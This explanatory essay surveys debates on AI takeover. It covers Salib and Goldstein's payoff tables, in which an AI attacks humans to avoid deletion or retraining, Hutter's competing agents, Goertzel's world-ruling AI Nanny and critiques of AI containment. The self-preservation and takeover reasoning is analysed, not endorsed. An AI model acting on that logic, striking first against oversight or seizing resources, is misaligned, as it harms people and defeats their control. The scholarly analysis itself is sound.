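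If the human property is worth 6 instead of 1, the system in the first row seizes it, so the huge returns that Hanson promised savers would also make them more tempting to rob. A very large number of small AIs is also no safer than a moderate number. With a million of them, one small theft might have only a one in a million chance of making the law collapse, which gives each thief an expected loss of 0.0001. They would all steal, and together they would destroy the law, which they all valued. Human societies solve the same problem by catching and punishing individual thieves. Doing this with AIs would require someone with both the strength to punish an AI and a reason to do it on a human's behalf.

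### A game with nothing to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, work out a similar proposal in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They consider AIs that can plan over long periods, reason strategically about what people will do and pursue goals that partly conflict with human ones. They focus on AIs of "moderate power", which people can no longer reliably control but which would run a real risk in an all-out fight.

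Under present law such an AI is property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the company. The AI can foresee this and so has reason to strike first, which people can also foresee. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently disable the other side, and for humans it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

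| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AI gets more by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs ranked in the same order would produce it. Threatening the AI with punishment has no effect, since it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

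An obvious improvement would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or made to change their goals. In the article's version of that game, humans can still make the AI work almost entirely for them. If they exploit it and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This produces a kind of peace, but only while humans keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it would do better by attacking.

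Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is also fragile. If the reward for a successful one-sided attack in the original game is reduced from 5,000 to 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can help. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by ignoring it. The right would also be hard to believe in. Any protection for the AI leaves humans worse off, so the AI has to expect them to withdraw it when the loss becomes too large, particularly if they fear how strong the AI will be later.

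### Peace through 1,667 small deals

The authors propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs could not rely on a treaty promising not to destroy each other, because after a successful breach there would be no court left and perhaps nobody to bring a case. But they could make ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

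In a single deal, a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of 3, so both come out with 3. Without enforcement, each does better by cheating. Both expect this, so they stay at 1. If courts make cheaters pay, both do best by keeping the bargain. The property and injury claims support the contracts, because an AI gains nothing from a payment that its owner can confiscate, and someone who may legally destroy the AI can dictate any terms.

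A single deal brings each side 3, far less than the 5,000 an attack might bring. But an attack happens only once, while deals can continue indefinitely. In this model, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Trade creates this extra value, whereas a right not to be deleted only transfers value from one side to the other.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That is too optimistic. If each player values the next deal at a fraction d of the present one, an endless series of deals is worth

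3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. If a player discounts the future by more than 0.06 per cent per deal, no number of deals will be enough unless the deals become more valuable over time. With one deal a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, which isn't demanding. With one a week, it is about 3 per cent. A risk that trade will stop has the same effect as impatience. If there is a one in a thousand chance after each deal that humans repeal the law or the AI stops needing them, the series is worth 3,000 on average, so attacking is better.

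The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In reality it would presumably keep its earnings, so past deals would not affect its decision. An AI that has made ten thousand deals should still attack if it expects fewer than 1,667 more. Peace therefore requires that there always be a long future of trade ahead, and it is most at risk when one side can see that the other will soon have nothing left to sell. The authors do accept that their result requires a game without a fixed last round.

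Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 to both sides, peace is not certain. A player that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing by trying to trade. Mutual trade and mutual attack are therefore both stable, and each side has to guess which the other will choose. The authors think that passing a law on AI rights would help, because it would be a public and fairly costly signal that humans intend to trade.

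Hanson's retirement contracts are more fragile than a vaccine deal, in which each side quickly finds out whether the other has kept its word and little is at stake if it hasn't. They depend on a stronger party to keep honouring a large debt for decades to people who have nothing more to give it.

### What humans would still have to sell

This raises Chalmers's objection again, that humans may have too little to offer AIs. Hanson relied on humans' savings, but Salib and Goldstein think human resources would keep the peace only until AIs had acquired them. They think lasting peace requires human work to remain valuable to AIs.

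They argue that AIs could gain from hiring people, even if AIs were better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, since doing the taxes herself would lose her $500 in fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its computers, because it could then use the chip time needed to steer repair robots to find more primes.

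In the example, whether people are useful to the AI depends on what it is short of. They are useful if it lacks chips, because they can work without any, but they become competitors if it lacks energy, which they need to live and use less productively than the AI does. The paper says that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

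Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Hanson's horses may still have had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but those jobs didn't pay for their feed. The authors expect human workers to do very well if their work keeps valuable chips running, but the theory is just as consistent with those workers doing badly.

The weaker side may also have to give up much of what it owns. In the article's example, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than that is better for both. If the AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 per cent, it could expect about 93 per cent from fighting, so it would accept a peaceful split only if humans kept less than 7 per cent. Some splits would still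 be better for both sides than war, but if humans owned half the world when the AI reached this strength, the AI would fight to overturn their property rights. Future gains from trade would reduce this incentive to fight by giving the AI another reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein agree with Chalmers that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humanity with trivial losses and had no use for human work. But they argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because it would also need to win before people could destroy the things it wanted.

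### One player or millions of copies

The article treats AIs as a single player, which its authors don't consider much of a simplification. They think the first human-level AI could plausibly be the only one that matters, partly because it may draw investment away from rivals. Even millions of copies would act as one decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate, like the copy clans Shulman described.

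In Hanson's argument, an AI respects human property because it needs the law for its dealings with other AIs, whereas in theirs it expects to gain more from trading with humans than from robbing them, which could be true even of the only AI in the world. The two arguments can support each other. An AI that is losing interest in trade with humans might still want to protect its reputation among other AIs, and AIs that have agreed to exclude humans from the law's protection might still find human labour useful.

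Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and with one another. If they do, AIs will have a stake in the legal system, and Hanson's V will be large. The size of p will depend on whether humans and AIs bring their disputes to the same courts.

More AIs could also make things worse. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight, because coordinated copies could soon outnumber humans many times over and become too strong for the incentives to work. They would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves and a general right to privacy, since privacy might let them develop new abilities in secret. Humans would then have to enforce limits on the number and strength of AIs that, by assumption, they can no longer reliably control. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property and contracts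 has something to lose, so courts can threaten to take it away.

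## 2012: Hutter's competing agents and Goertzel's single guardian system

Hanson's retirement contracts were meant for a world of many AIs that need the law for their own dealings. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, writing for the same symposium, treated such a world as the default, while Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher who contributed, wanted to build one AI strong enough to stop it from forming before people understood the risks.

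### A society short of computing power

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agreed with nearly everything Chalmers had written, but thought Chalmers had not explained what a society of superintelligent beings might be like. Hutter imagined a virtual world, or "vorld", inhabited by software agents intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors. As a first picture of it, he suggested an online world such as Second Life filled with scanned human minds.

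Hutter gave only a brief reason for assuming many agents. He argued that the real world contains many individuals who have some freedom and who both cooperate and compete, and that a virtual world would plausibly start out with features of the society that made it. This argument is about how people might set up a virtual world, and it doesn't address whether one AI project, such as the first to build a self-improving AI, could overpower all the others.

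Hutter argues that the outcome depends on how the virtual world uses its computing power. If the total never grows, he expects new inventions, fashions and perhaps sudden collapses, but thinks an intelligence explosion implausible even if the agents find better algorithms. If extra power speeds up the agents and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power goes into adding more agents, none of them becomes much more intelligent. The society as a whole may invent things faster, and might even count as an intelligent being, as an ant colony arguably does. Hutter is doubtful, because he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part in them. He expects individual intelligence to keep rising if each agent gets more and more computing power and has to compete with the others.

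### What selection does to goals

Hutter wrote that people could try out many different goals in the first agents, but that "ultimately we will lose control" as the agents build others. He argued that agents that want computing power will tend to get more of it than other agents. They will spread while the others perish, until most of the population has the goal of competing for resources. Building more computers will not end the shortage, because the population will soon use up whatever there is. The agents will be peaceful only when peace benefits them. Hutter thought it often would, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He expected the world to be neither heaven nor hell, since the winners would enjoy the struggle and the losers would hate it.

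As an invented example of how fast this could work, suppose one agent in a million is a resource-seeker, and resource-seekers multiply 10 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. They would make up half the population after 145 generations, which is less than three years if a generation lasts a week. So in Hutter's society the values the first builders chose hardly matter, whereas Chalmers and Yudkowsky thought those values might determine everything that followed.

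But selection acts on what agents do, and agents with very different goals may do the same things. An agent that wants to hold a billion concerts in a thousand years has as much reason to collect computers now as one that wants computers for their own sake. Selection would not remove it until it began using those computers for concerts. The agents in danger are those that want something immediately, such as leisure, or that help their rivals to their own disadvantage. Hutter was probably right about how the survivors would behave, but he had less reason to think they would all want the same thing.

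He thought the process might have an end point. With Shane Legg, he had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had given it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ. The sum runs over all computable environments. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. Competition should produce agents that come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows. Hutter suggested studying a society of these agents mathematically, for instance to learn whether they would trust their teachers or threaten them. Awret gives "superintelligent machine sociology" as an example of such research.

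Hutter added that among agents so near the maximum, a tiny advantage might determine survival or power, just as a split second can decide a race in which the winner takes everything. He called the analogy weak, but if it holds at all, a society of near-equals may not last long.

### The exception for a single ruler

Hutter allowed that agents might collaborate worldwide instead of competing, provided that somebody could quickly eliminate violators. This might require a single powerful government, no privacy and very little freedom, as in an anthill. A society might also stay orderly by limiting creativity so severely that it produced only conformists. Hutter thought such societies might be better viewed as one organism or collective mind. He added that a vorld might have only one inhabitant from the start. These "monistic" vorlds could be more peaceful, but he set them aside, so his prediction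 of competing agents assumes that no single agent or government is in control.

He also said little about who would own the computers. Hutter mentioned that copy protection, which Second Life has, could stop agents from copying virtual objects and one another. The operator of a vorld could decide who may make copies and how much computing power each agent gets, and could switch off any agent that objected. If no agent inside the vorld could reach the computers, they would all be living under a singleton, however many of them were competing. Hutter expected the agents to design the computers and the factories that build them, so control might eventually pass to them, but he didn't explain how they would get it from the first operator.

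### Cheap lives and slow neighbours

Hutter expected some changes long before any explosion. Without copy protection or copyright laws, copying an agent would take only the memory and computing power to run the copy. Because people could modify copies cheaply, life would become far more varied but also less valuable. He argued that societies value a life partly because it is expensive to replace. Machines had lowered the value of physical labour, and he thought governments would stop paying his own salary once a digital version of him could do the same research for almost nothing. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous sport, since they would lose at most a day. He wrote that it might be ethically acceptable to freeze, slow down, modify or even kill AIs if they were abundant or had backups, and that laws against experimenting on them might never appear.

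Hanson and Shulman had made similar predictions about emulations. Hutter went further, from the price of a life to the ethics of ending it. If copies are cheap, an employer can easily replace a worker, but this is no comfort to a worker with no backup, or one whose copies have lived separate lives for years. The prediction about laws also assumes that the agents would have no say in making them.

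Biological humans would watch this from outside. In what Hutter called an inward explosion, the agents turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, until they reach "computronium", the best computer that the matter could form. Humans soon cannot follow events, even by replaying recordings in slow motion. In an outward explosion, the agents turn more and more matter into computers. Humans then have to compete with them for resources and can probably only flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. Hutter thought that the balance between the two would depend on external constraints. His account of selection suggests that outward growth would come eventually, since inward growth stops at computronium and the surviving agents would be those that wanted more.

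In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Hutter's the best response to Chalmers besides his own. He learned little that was new, but he found Hutter "relatively savvy on social issues". He disagreed with Hutter about the outsiders. Foragers found farming societies harder to understand the faster those societies changed, and farmers found the same with industrial cities, but neither reached a point where understanding became impossible. Hanson also doubted that the newcomers would quickly displace everyone else. Farmers took the foragers' land because farming needs land, but industry needs much less of it, and farming has continued while the industrial economy has doubled many times.

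The comparison is less reassuring if the new economy doubles quickly. Hanson had counted ten doublings of the industrial economy so far. If the new economy doubled every month, humans could be tolerated for as many doublings as farming has been and still lose their land within a year. One of his readers added that once AIs dominated the economy, markets would serve what AIs wanted, so today's land prices were a poor guide.

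### A nanny for the planet

A society like Hutter's was one of the things Goertzel wanted to postpone. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed putting a machine in charge of the world for up to two centuries, although Goertzel ran two AI companies at the time and described himself as a rebel who hated bosses. He argued from five premises: nobody can realistically halt technological progress; as it continues, people need less money and less intelligence to do great damage; humans also become less able to monitor dangerous projects and stop them in time; a guardian AI would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably start a good intelligence explosion; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable, which is a value judgement.

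Goertzel illustrated the second premise with the example of a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists who team up with terrorists. He doubted that countries would hold back voluntarily, because if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. Bostrom had argued in 2004 that only a singleton could stop competition from wearing away what people value, whereas Goertzel proposed a single guardian system because he feared accidents and malice.

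His AI Nanny would be above humans in intelligence by roughly as much as humans are above apes, which makes it an AI+ but not an AI++. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical, and would control a huge number of robots. It would also have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. An explicit set of goals would determine its actions, and its builders would program it to:

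- keep its built-in goals unchanged
- avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food and housing
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
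- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals

Goertzel's Nanny would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it could stop any challenger and would control much of what happened in the world. Its builders would give it power and hold back its intelligence, whereas the winning AIs in Yudkowsky's scenarios gain power by improving themselves faster than everyone else. Goertzel accepted that this would require either one party that installed the Nanny without asking permission or more cooperation between the strongest governments than existed at the time, and he thought both conceivable. He wrote that if people suspected the developers of keeping a secret override, somebody would probably capture and torture them for the password. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make such an override less likely.

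The Nanny was also meant to be temporary. After the 200 years, Goertzel hoped to exist as many copies, some much as he was in 2012 and others merged with AI minds, and he wanted the same for anyone who wished it. He saw the singleton as a way to reach a future with an enormous variety of minds.

The Nanny might stay in power past its deadline, however. Goertzel suggested launching it for another couple of centuries if people had not solved the hard problems by then. The abstract of his symposium article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), even mentions a Nanny that would prevent an explosion "eternally". When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Britain introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed it every year since. Another noticed that two of the Nanny's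 goals conflict, because it must block technologies that threaten its work, but the handover requires research on an AI more powerful than itself. Shulman suggested that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised research. That would remove the conflict but let the Nanny, or whoever advised it, decide who may build its successor.

### Whether it would be easier than Friendly AI

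Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that the Nanny might be "FAI-complete", meaning that building it would require solving the whole problem of Friendly AI. Some readers who replied to Althaus agreed. One thought the Nanny would be even harder to build than Friendly AI, since it must be safe and also carry out a specific wish. Another argued that limiting an AI's intelligence leaves most of the difficulty in place if the AI still controls the world. Whether people object to a plan depends partly on its presentation, so the Nanny could win approval for an objectionable plan by dividing it into innocent-looking steps. If the Nanny is open to correction, people may also talk it into bad changes.

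Goertzel had heard this kind of objection and found it "wholly implausible". He thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself in this way. He was less confident about how to state the goals precisely, which he called a tough problem with no perfect solution. He admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it was misinterpreting its instructions. Asked what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw soon after the launch, he answered "Oops." He thought the Nanny only had to be better than the alternatives.

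The Nanny needs good goals as much as a Friendly AI does, because it would run the world for up to 200 years. The other half of the problem is keeping those goals through self-improvement. The Nanny only postpones this until the handover, when somebody has to be sure that a more intelligent successor will stay safe. The critics therefore seem to be right about most of the difficulty, although the extra research time would be very valuable if the Nanny worked.

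The first half may also be harder with some kinds of AI than others. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AI into a Nanny if its designers had written its goals explicitly, as in his own OpenCog project. It might be much harder with a close copy of the human brain, because the designers would understand its workings less well. If the first advanced AIs were scanned minds, like those in Hutter's example, the builders of a Nanny would have to start with the harder kind.

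Goertzel also discussed whether the Nanny would seek power for its own ends. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI with goals would try to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that the argument was mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs that compete with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. This is close to Hutter's view that competition produces agents that seek resources, and that a world with a single inhabitant might be different. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser agreed that the future was unlikely to be a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but said that Omohundro's argument had never depended on such competition. He seems to be right, since a lone AI told to abolish disease could do so sooner with more laboratories, whether or not anyone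 else wanted them.

### How closely rivals would have to follow

For Hutter's society to last, its members have to keep up with one another. He quotes a rule from Yudkowsky under which AIs double their speed at ever shorter intervals. If separate projects followed it, one that started six months late would fall hopelessly behind, and Chalmers gives a similar example. Hutter avoids the problem by putting all his agents into one virtual world whose computing power grows for the society as a whole. He has to assume that the leading agents cannot keep the new computers for themselves, or at least cannot use them to get rid of the others.

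Goertzel's plan fails if rivals follow too closely. Chalmers feared that it would be obsolete before it was finished because a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time somebody had finished a Nanny at one level, he expected an ordinary AI to exist one level higher. Suppose that the Nanny project reaches a level of intelligence L years before its closest rival, and then needs d years to turn its AI into a Nanny. Ordinary AI takes g years to rise by one level. The Nanny is ready first if

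d < L + g

If the extra work takes three years, the project needs these leads:

| Time for ordinary AI to rise one level | Lead the Nanny project needs |
|---|---|
| 5 years | None |
| 2 years | More than 1 year |
| 6 months | More than 2.5 years |
| 1 month | More than 2 years and 11 months |

Goertzel's Nanny proposal suits a slow takeoff, because in a fast one the Nanny's builders would need almost as long a lead as builders of a Friendly AI who planned to finish first.

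Goertzel considered how a Nanny would deal with somebody who was building a more intelligent machine. He compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. That is a good answer once the Nanny is running, because its opponents would then have only human intelligence. Chalmers was worried about the years before that, as was one of Goertzel's readers, who expected several human-level AIs to appear at around the same time, some of them warlike.

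Chalmers thought that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid the problem, but he doubted that such coordination was feasible. If even one group broke away before the Nanny was complete, the result could be worse than if nobody had tried to build one. He did not say why, but one possible reason is that the group would take with it much of what the project had learned.

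His objection is weaker if the Nanny is already in place when the rival appears. An AI that is one level higher but confined to a single laboratory's computers might still lose to one that controls the world's robots and can cut off its rival's power. But the Nanny would have to keep finding such laboratories for up to 200 years without rapidly becoming more intelligent itself. Goertzel's second premise implies that dangerous projects would need fewer people and less money over time, unless the Nanny held back technology in general and not only AI.

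## 2010 to 2012: survey papers and the first superintelligence

In three surveys, researchers at or close to the Singularity Institute summarised the case for worrying about superintelligence. They had a lot to cover in a few pages, and none of them argued at length that one AI would come to dominate, but some of their most important advice makes sense only if one does. In their chapter, one of the three surveys, Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that Goertzel's AI Nanny would be any easier to build than a Friendly AI, yet they wanted a Friendly AI to do one of the Nanny's main jobs, stopping other people from building dangerous systems.

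### The first replicator

Near the end of their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues compared human intelligence with the first strand of RNA that could copy itself. That molecule was crude, but it matters in the history of life because it came first. They suggested that humans may likewise owe their place in history to being the first intelligent species, since cleverer ones are surely possible. The first self-improving AIs could matter for the same reason, and their values might shape civilisations far beyond Earth.

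The comparison supports the claim that being first matters, but it doesn't suggest that one AI would rule. The first replicator's descendants inherited much of the same chemistry but no common purpose, and they have competed with and eaten one another for billions of years. If AI followed this pattern, parts of the first system's design might survive in billions of later AIs with different goals.

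The conclusion that the first AI's *values* would survive depends on its goals staying the same from one version to the next. The authors argue that they would, because a mind judges a proposed change by its current goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and an AI that could foresee the effects of rewriting itself would usually refuse to change its goals. This argument covers changes that the AI makes deliberately, but not changes that a thief or a customer makes to a copy, or what happens when many copies with slightly different goals compete.

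Yudkowsky and colleagues knew about the problem of competition. Following Bostrom's 2004 argument, they expected AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure to spend resources on reproducing rather than on supporting humans. They also thought that by the time somebody found the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of an AI at high speed.

The survey papers tended to discuss many AIs when explaining the danger and one AI when describing the remedy. For instance, they argued against giving an AI a fixed list of today's moral rules, because an AI with the values of 1800 "might now be fighting to reestablish slavery". This is a good argument against fixed rules, but it assumes that the AI had opponents who were able to end slavery against its will. A single dominant AI with those values would have kept slavery in place, so it would have had no need to fight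 to reestablish it.

### A question set aside

Eden, Moor and colleagues published Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed by a critical comment from Hanson. Unlike the 2010 paper, the chapter openly mentions the dispute about whether a takeoff would end in a stable balance among several superintelligences or in a singleton. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that people also disagreed about how fast or local the takeoff would be, and added, "We will not discuss these complex issues here."

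The word "local" refers to the main point of dispute in 2008. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the local explosion he doubted, in which one big innovation in an AI's software lets a small team race ahead.

This omission matters because the chapter's advice depends on what was left out. Muehlhauser and Salamon consider safety measures that don't require giving an AI the right goals, such as confining it, installing tripwires that shut it down if it behaves dangerously, or building an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They argue that even if these measures worked, they might only delay the danger, because other teams might soon build AIs with worse safeguards. But they think a Friendly AI that was far enough ahead "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs."

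With that sentence, the chapter takes a position on the question it had just set aside. An AI that can permanently stop everyone on Earth from building a certain kind of machine is very nearly a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The chapter doesn't specify how much lead time would be enough, which is most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. It presents the first system's dominance as the solution here, but elsewhere treats it as a danger, suggesting that the race to build AI may be "winner take all", which would give governments and companies reason to hurry.

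They are equally definite about the practical problem, writing that "Our first superhuman AI must be a safe superhuman AI" because people may not get a second chance. Muehlhauser had asked readers for comments before publication, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and one of them objected to a sentence about having only one chance. The reader wrote that people had already failed to build safe AI a million times and were still here, but that they could not survive a failure that ended everything. The objection matters here because whether a failure ends everything depends partly on whether anything else is strong enough to contain it.

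One of the chapter's best-known comparisons doesn't require a single dominant system. The chapter argues that people could not negotiate with machines that surpassed them in science, manufacturing and strategy, just as chimpanzees and dolphins can't negotiate with humans. But chimpanzees face several billion humans, who compete with one another and disagree about nearly everything, including chimpanzees. Some people run reserves for them and others cut down their forests. Chimpanzees have survived so far, but in much smaller numbers than before and with no say in how they are treated. The comparison probably describes life among many superintelligences better than life under one.

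### Copies and near-copies

Muehlhauser and Salamon think progress might suddenly speed up because "a large population of greater-than-human machine intelligences" could produce a rapid series of improvements. They call the "self" in "self-improvement" something of a misnomer, because an AI might edit its own code while running, but it might also create new AIs that run independently. Several AIs, perhaps including brain emulations, might also design the next generation together.

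Muehlhauser and Salamon connect these populations with a single winner through the "copy clan", a group of copies that share goals and so avoid many of the problems people have in working together. If it can divide up the work, a copy clan whose income rises a hundredfold can buy a hundred times as many working hours in a day, which a person can't do. It can then invest what it earns in better AI, so an early advantage compounds. Muehlhauser and Salamon also give the example of the pharmacy chain CVS, which can copy an improvement in its prescription system to every one of its 4,000-plus stores without sharing it with competitors.

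Compounding alone doesn't produce a single winner, though. Suppose one clan starts out 10 per cent larger than another. If both grow by the same percentage each year, so that

dx/dt = r × x

the leader will still be exactly 10 per cent larger after a thousand years. For the gap to widen, a larger clan has to grow by a larger percentage, for example according to

dx/dt = r × x²

The leader's size then goes to infinity in a finite time, like the number of researchers in Solomonoff's equations, when its rival has grown to only 11 times its starting size. The chapter's claim about early advantages needs growth of roughly this second kind, but the chapter doesn't specify which kind to expect.

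They do give one reason for expecting something like it. In a footnote, they borrow Hanson's observation that the tasks an AI can't yet do hold back all the others. If AIs did their share of AI design in almost no time while people did the rest at normal speed, the whole job would still take about as long as the human share.

| Share of design work that AIs do | Speed of progress compared with people alone |
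|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 51% | 2.04 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | Limited only by the machines |

Two projects that are one percentage point apart are nearly equal when AIs do half the work. Near full automation, the same gap separates a project that still has to wait for people from one that doesn't. A small lead could therefore become decisive quite late and without much warning, but only if the leader keeps its tools to itself. If it sells them when they can do 98 per cent of the work, its customers also become 50 times as fast.

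Easy copying can hurt a leader as well as help it. Software that can be copied in minutes is easy for an employee to sell or a spy to steal. But Muehlhauser and Salamon mention that if the first self-improving AIs depend partly on quantum computing, the laws of physics might prevent anyone from copying their exact state. Such an AI would be harder to steal, but its owner would also have no copy clan.

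The draft's readers had doubts about clans too. One of Muehlhauser's commenters imagined the members of a clan starting a research project by each taking one page of search results. Because they would all find the same things interesting, many of them would end up reading the same papers. Worse, they would share blind spots. "A billion einsteins", the commenter wrote, "might ignore quantum physics", so a clan might do very well in the short run without outdoing the rest of humanity at science. That seems a fair warning about exact copies. Near-copies with different training would share fewer blind spots, but their goals might also differ, which is the same difficulty Shulman had with superorganisms.

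The readers also discussed a problem with the idea of a most powerful AI. One suggested calling agent A more powerful than agent B if A reliably gets its way when the two share a world and want incompatible things. Another replied that A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, as sometimes happens among predators. The three could not then be ranked, and an AI that was ahead on one measure might still lose to another. Such a cycle is less likely if one AI is vastly ahead of the others in everything. Among closely matched AIs, it would make "the first superintelligence" a much less useful description of which one is in charge.

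### A genie with no rivals

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made the same assumption, explaining in a footnote that they wrote about a single AI "for simplicity". They accepted that several AIs might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and then compete for resources for years or decades. They thought the consequences could be even harder to predict than those of a singleton, but had no space to examine them. They also left out brain emulations and other AIs that copy the human mind. Leaving out both competing AIs and copies of the human mind excluded nearly everything that Hanson thought likely to happen.

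Their argument begins with a thought experiment about a "Golem Genie", named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders so literally that the result is disastrous. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it.

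Muehlhauser and Helm consider what the genie, which represents a superintelligence, might do under several moral theories. If it aims to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience for ever. If it aims to minimise human suffering, it might kill everyone painlessly. If it aims to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, since this is easier than building a world that suits everybody.

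The genie is dangerous because it is extremely powerful and extremely literal. Rivals would limit its power, though it would remain just as literal. If a thousand AIs of similar strength divided up the world, one whose only goal was to create tiny blissful minds might control a thousandth of the resources, and its neighbours might regard it much as people regard an eccentric millionaire. This would be strange, and perhaps unpleasant if the AI tried to expand, but people wouldn't need a perfect moral theory to survive it.

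The paper's psychological evidence applies however many AIs there are. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. They then sometimes used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained their choice. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had chosen looked solemn. If people know this little about why they want things, it will be hard for anyone to write down what they want for an AI.

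The assumption of a single AI causes more problems in Muehlhauser and Helm's discussion of rules. They cite Hanson's 2009 post on law as a proposal for "rule-abiding machines", and reply that a superintelligence would treat rules as obstacles and might delete the part of its code that contained them, or build new machines that lacked them. This is a strong objection to rules that programmers write into an AI. But Hanson's laws were to apply between parties. Other machines would enforce them, so an AI couldn't remove them by editing its own code. Muehlhauser and Helm also write that people would have to out-think a superintelligence for rules to work, but this is true only if no other machines can do so.

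Their preferred solution also assumes one system. They discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to program humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" into the world's first "seed AI", an AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence. Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The paper lists several unanswered questions about the proposal, including whose values to extrapolate. A single AI would have to combine everyone's wishes into one set of goals. With many AIs, each might represent different people, and negotiators rather than programmers would do much of the work of reconciling their wishes.

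In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any final goal would give an AI reasons to improve its technology and acquire resources. His clearest case was also a superintelligence that faced no significant opposition and could therefore set policy for the whole world.

### Hanson on "value totalitarians"

Hanson's printed comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon, reproduced in a later forum post as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, starts from three long historical trends. Human power has kept growing. Its growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps like those he described in 2008. Values have also changed, and faster when power grew faster. As in his reply to Chalmers, he concludes that older people will increasingly share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and have unfamiliar values.

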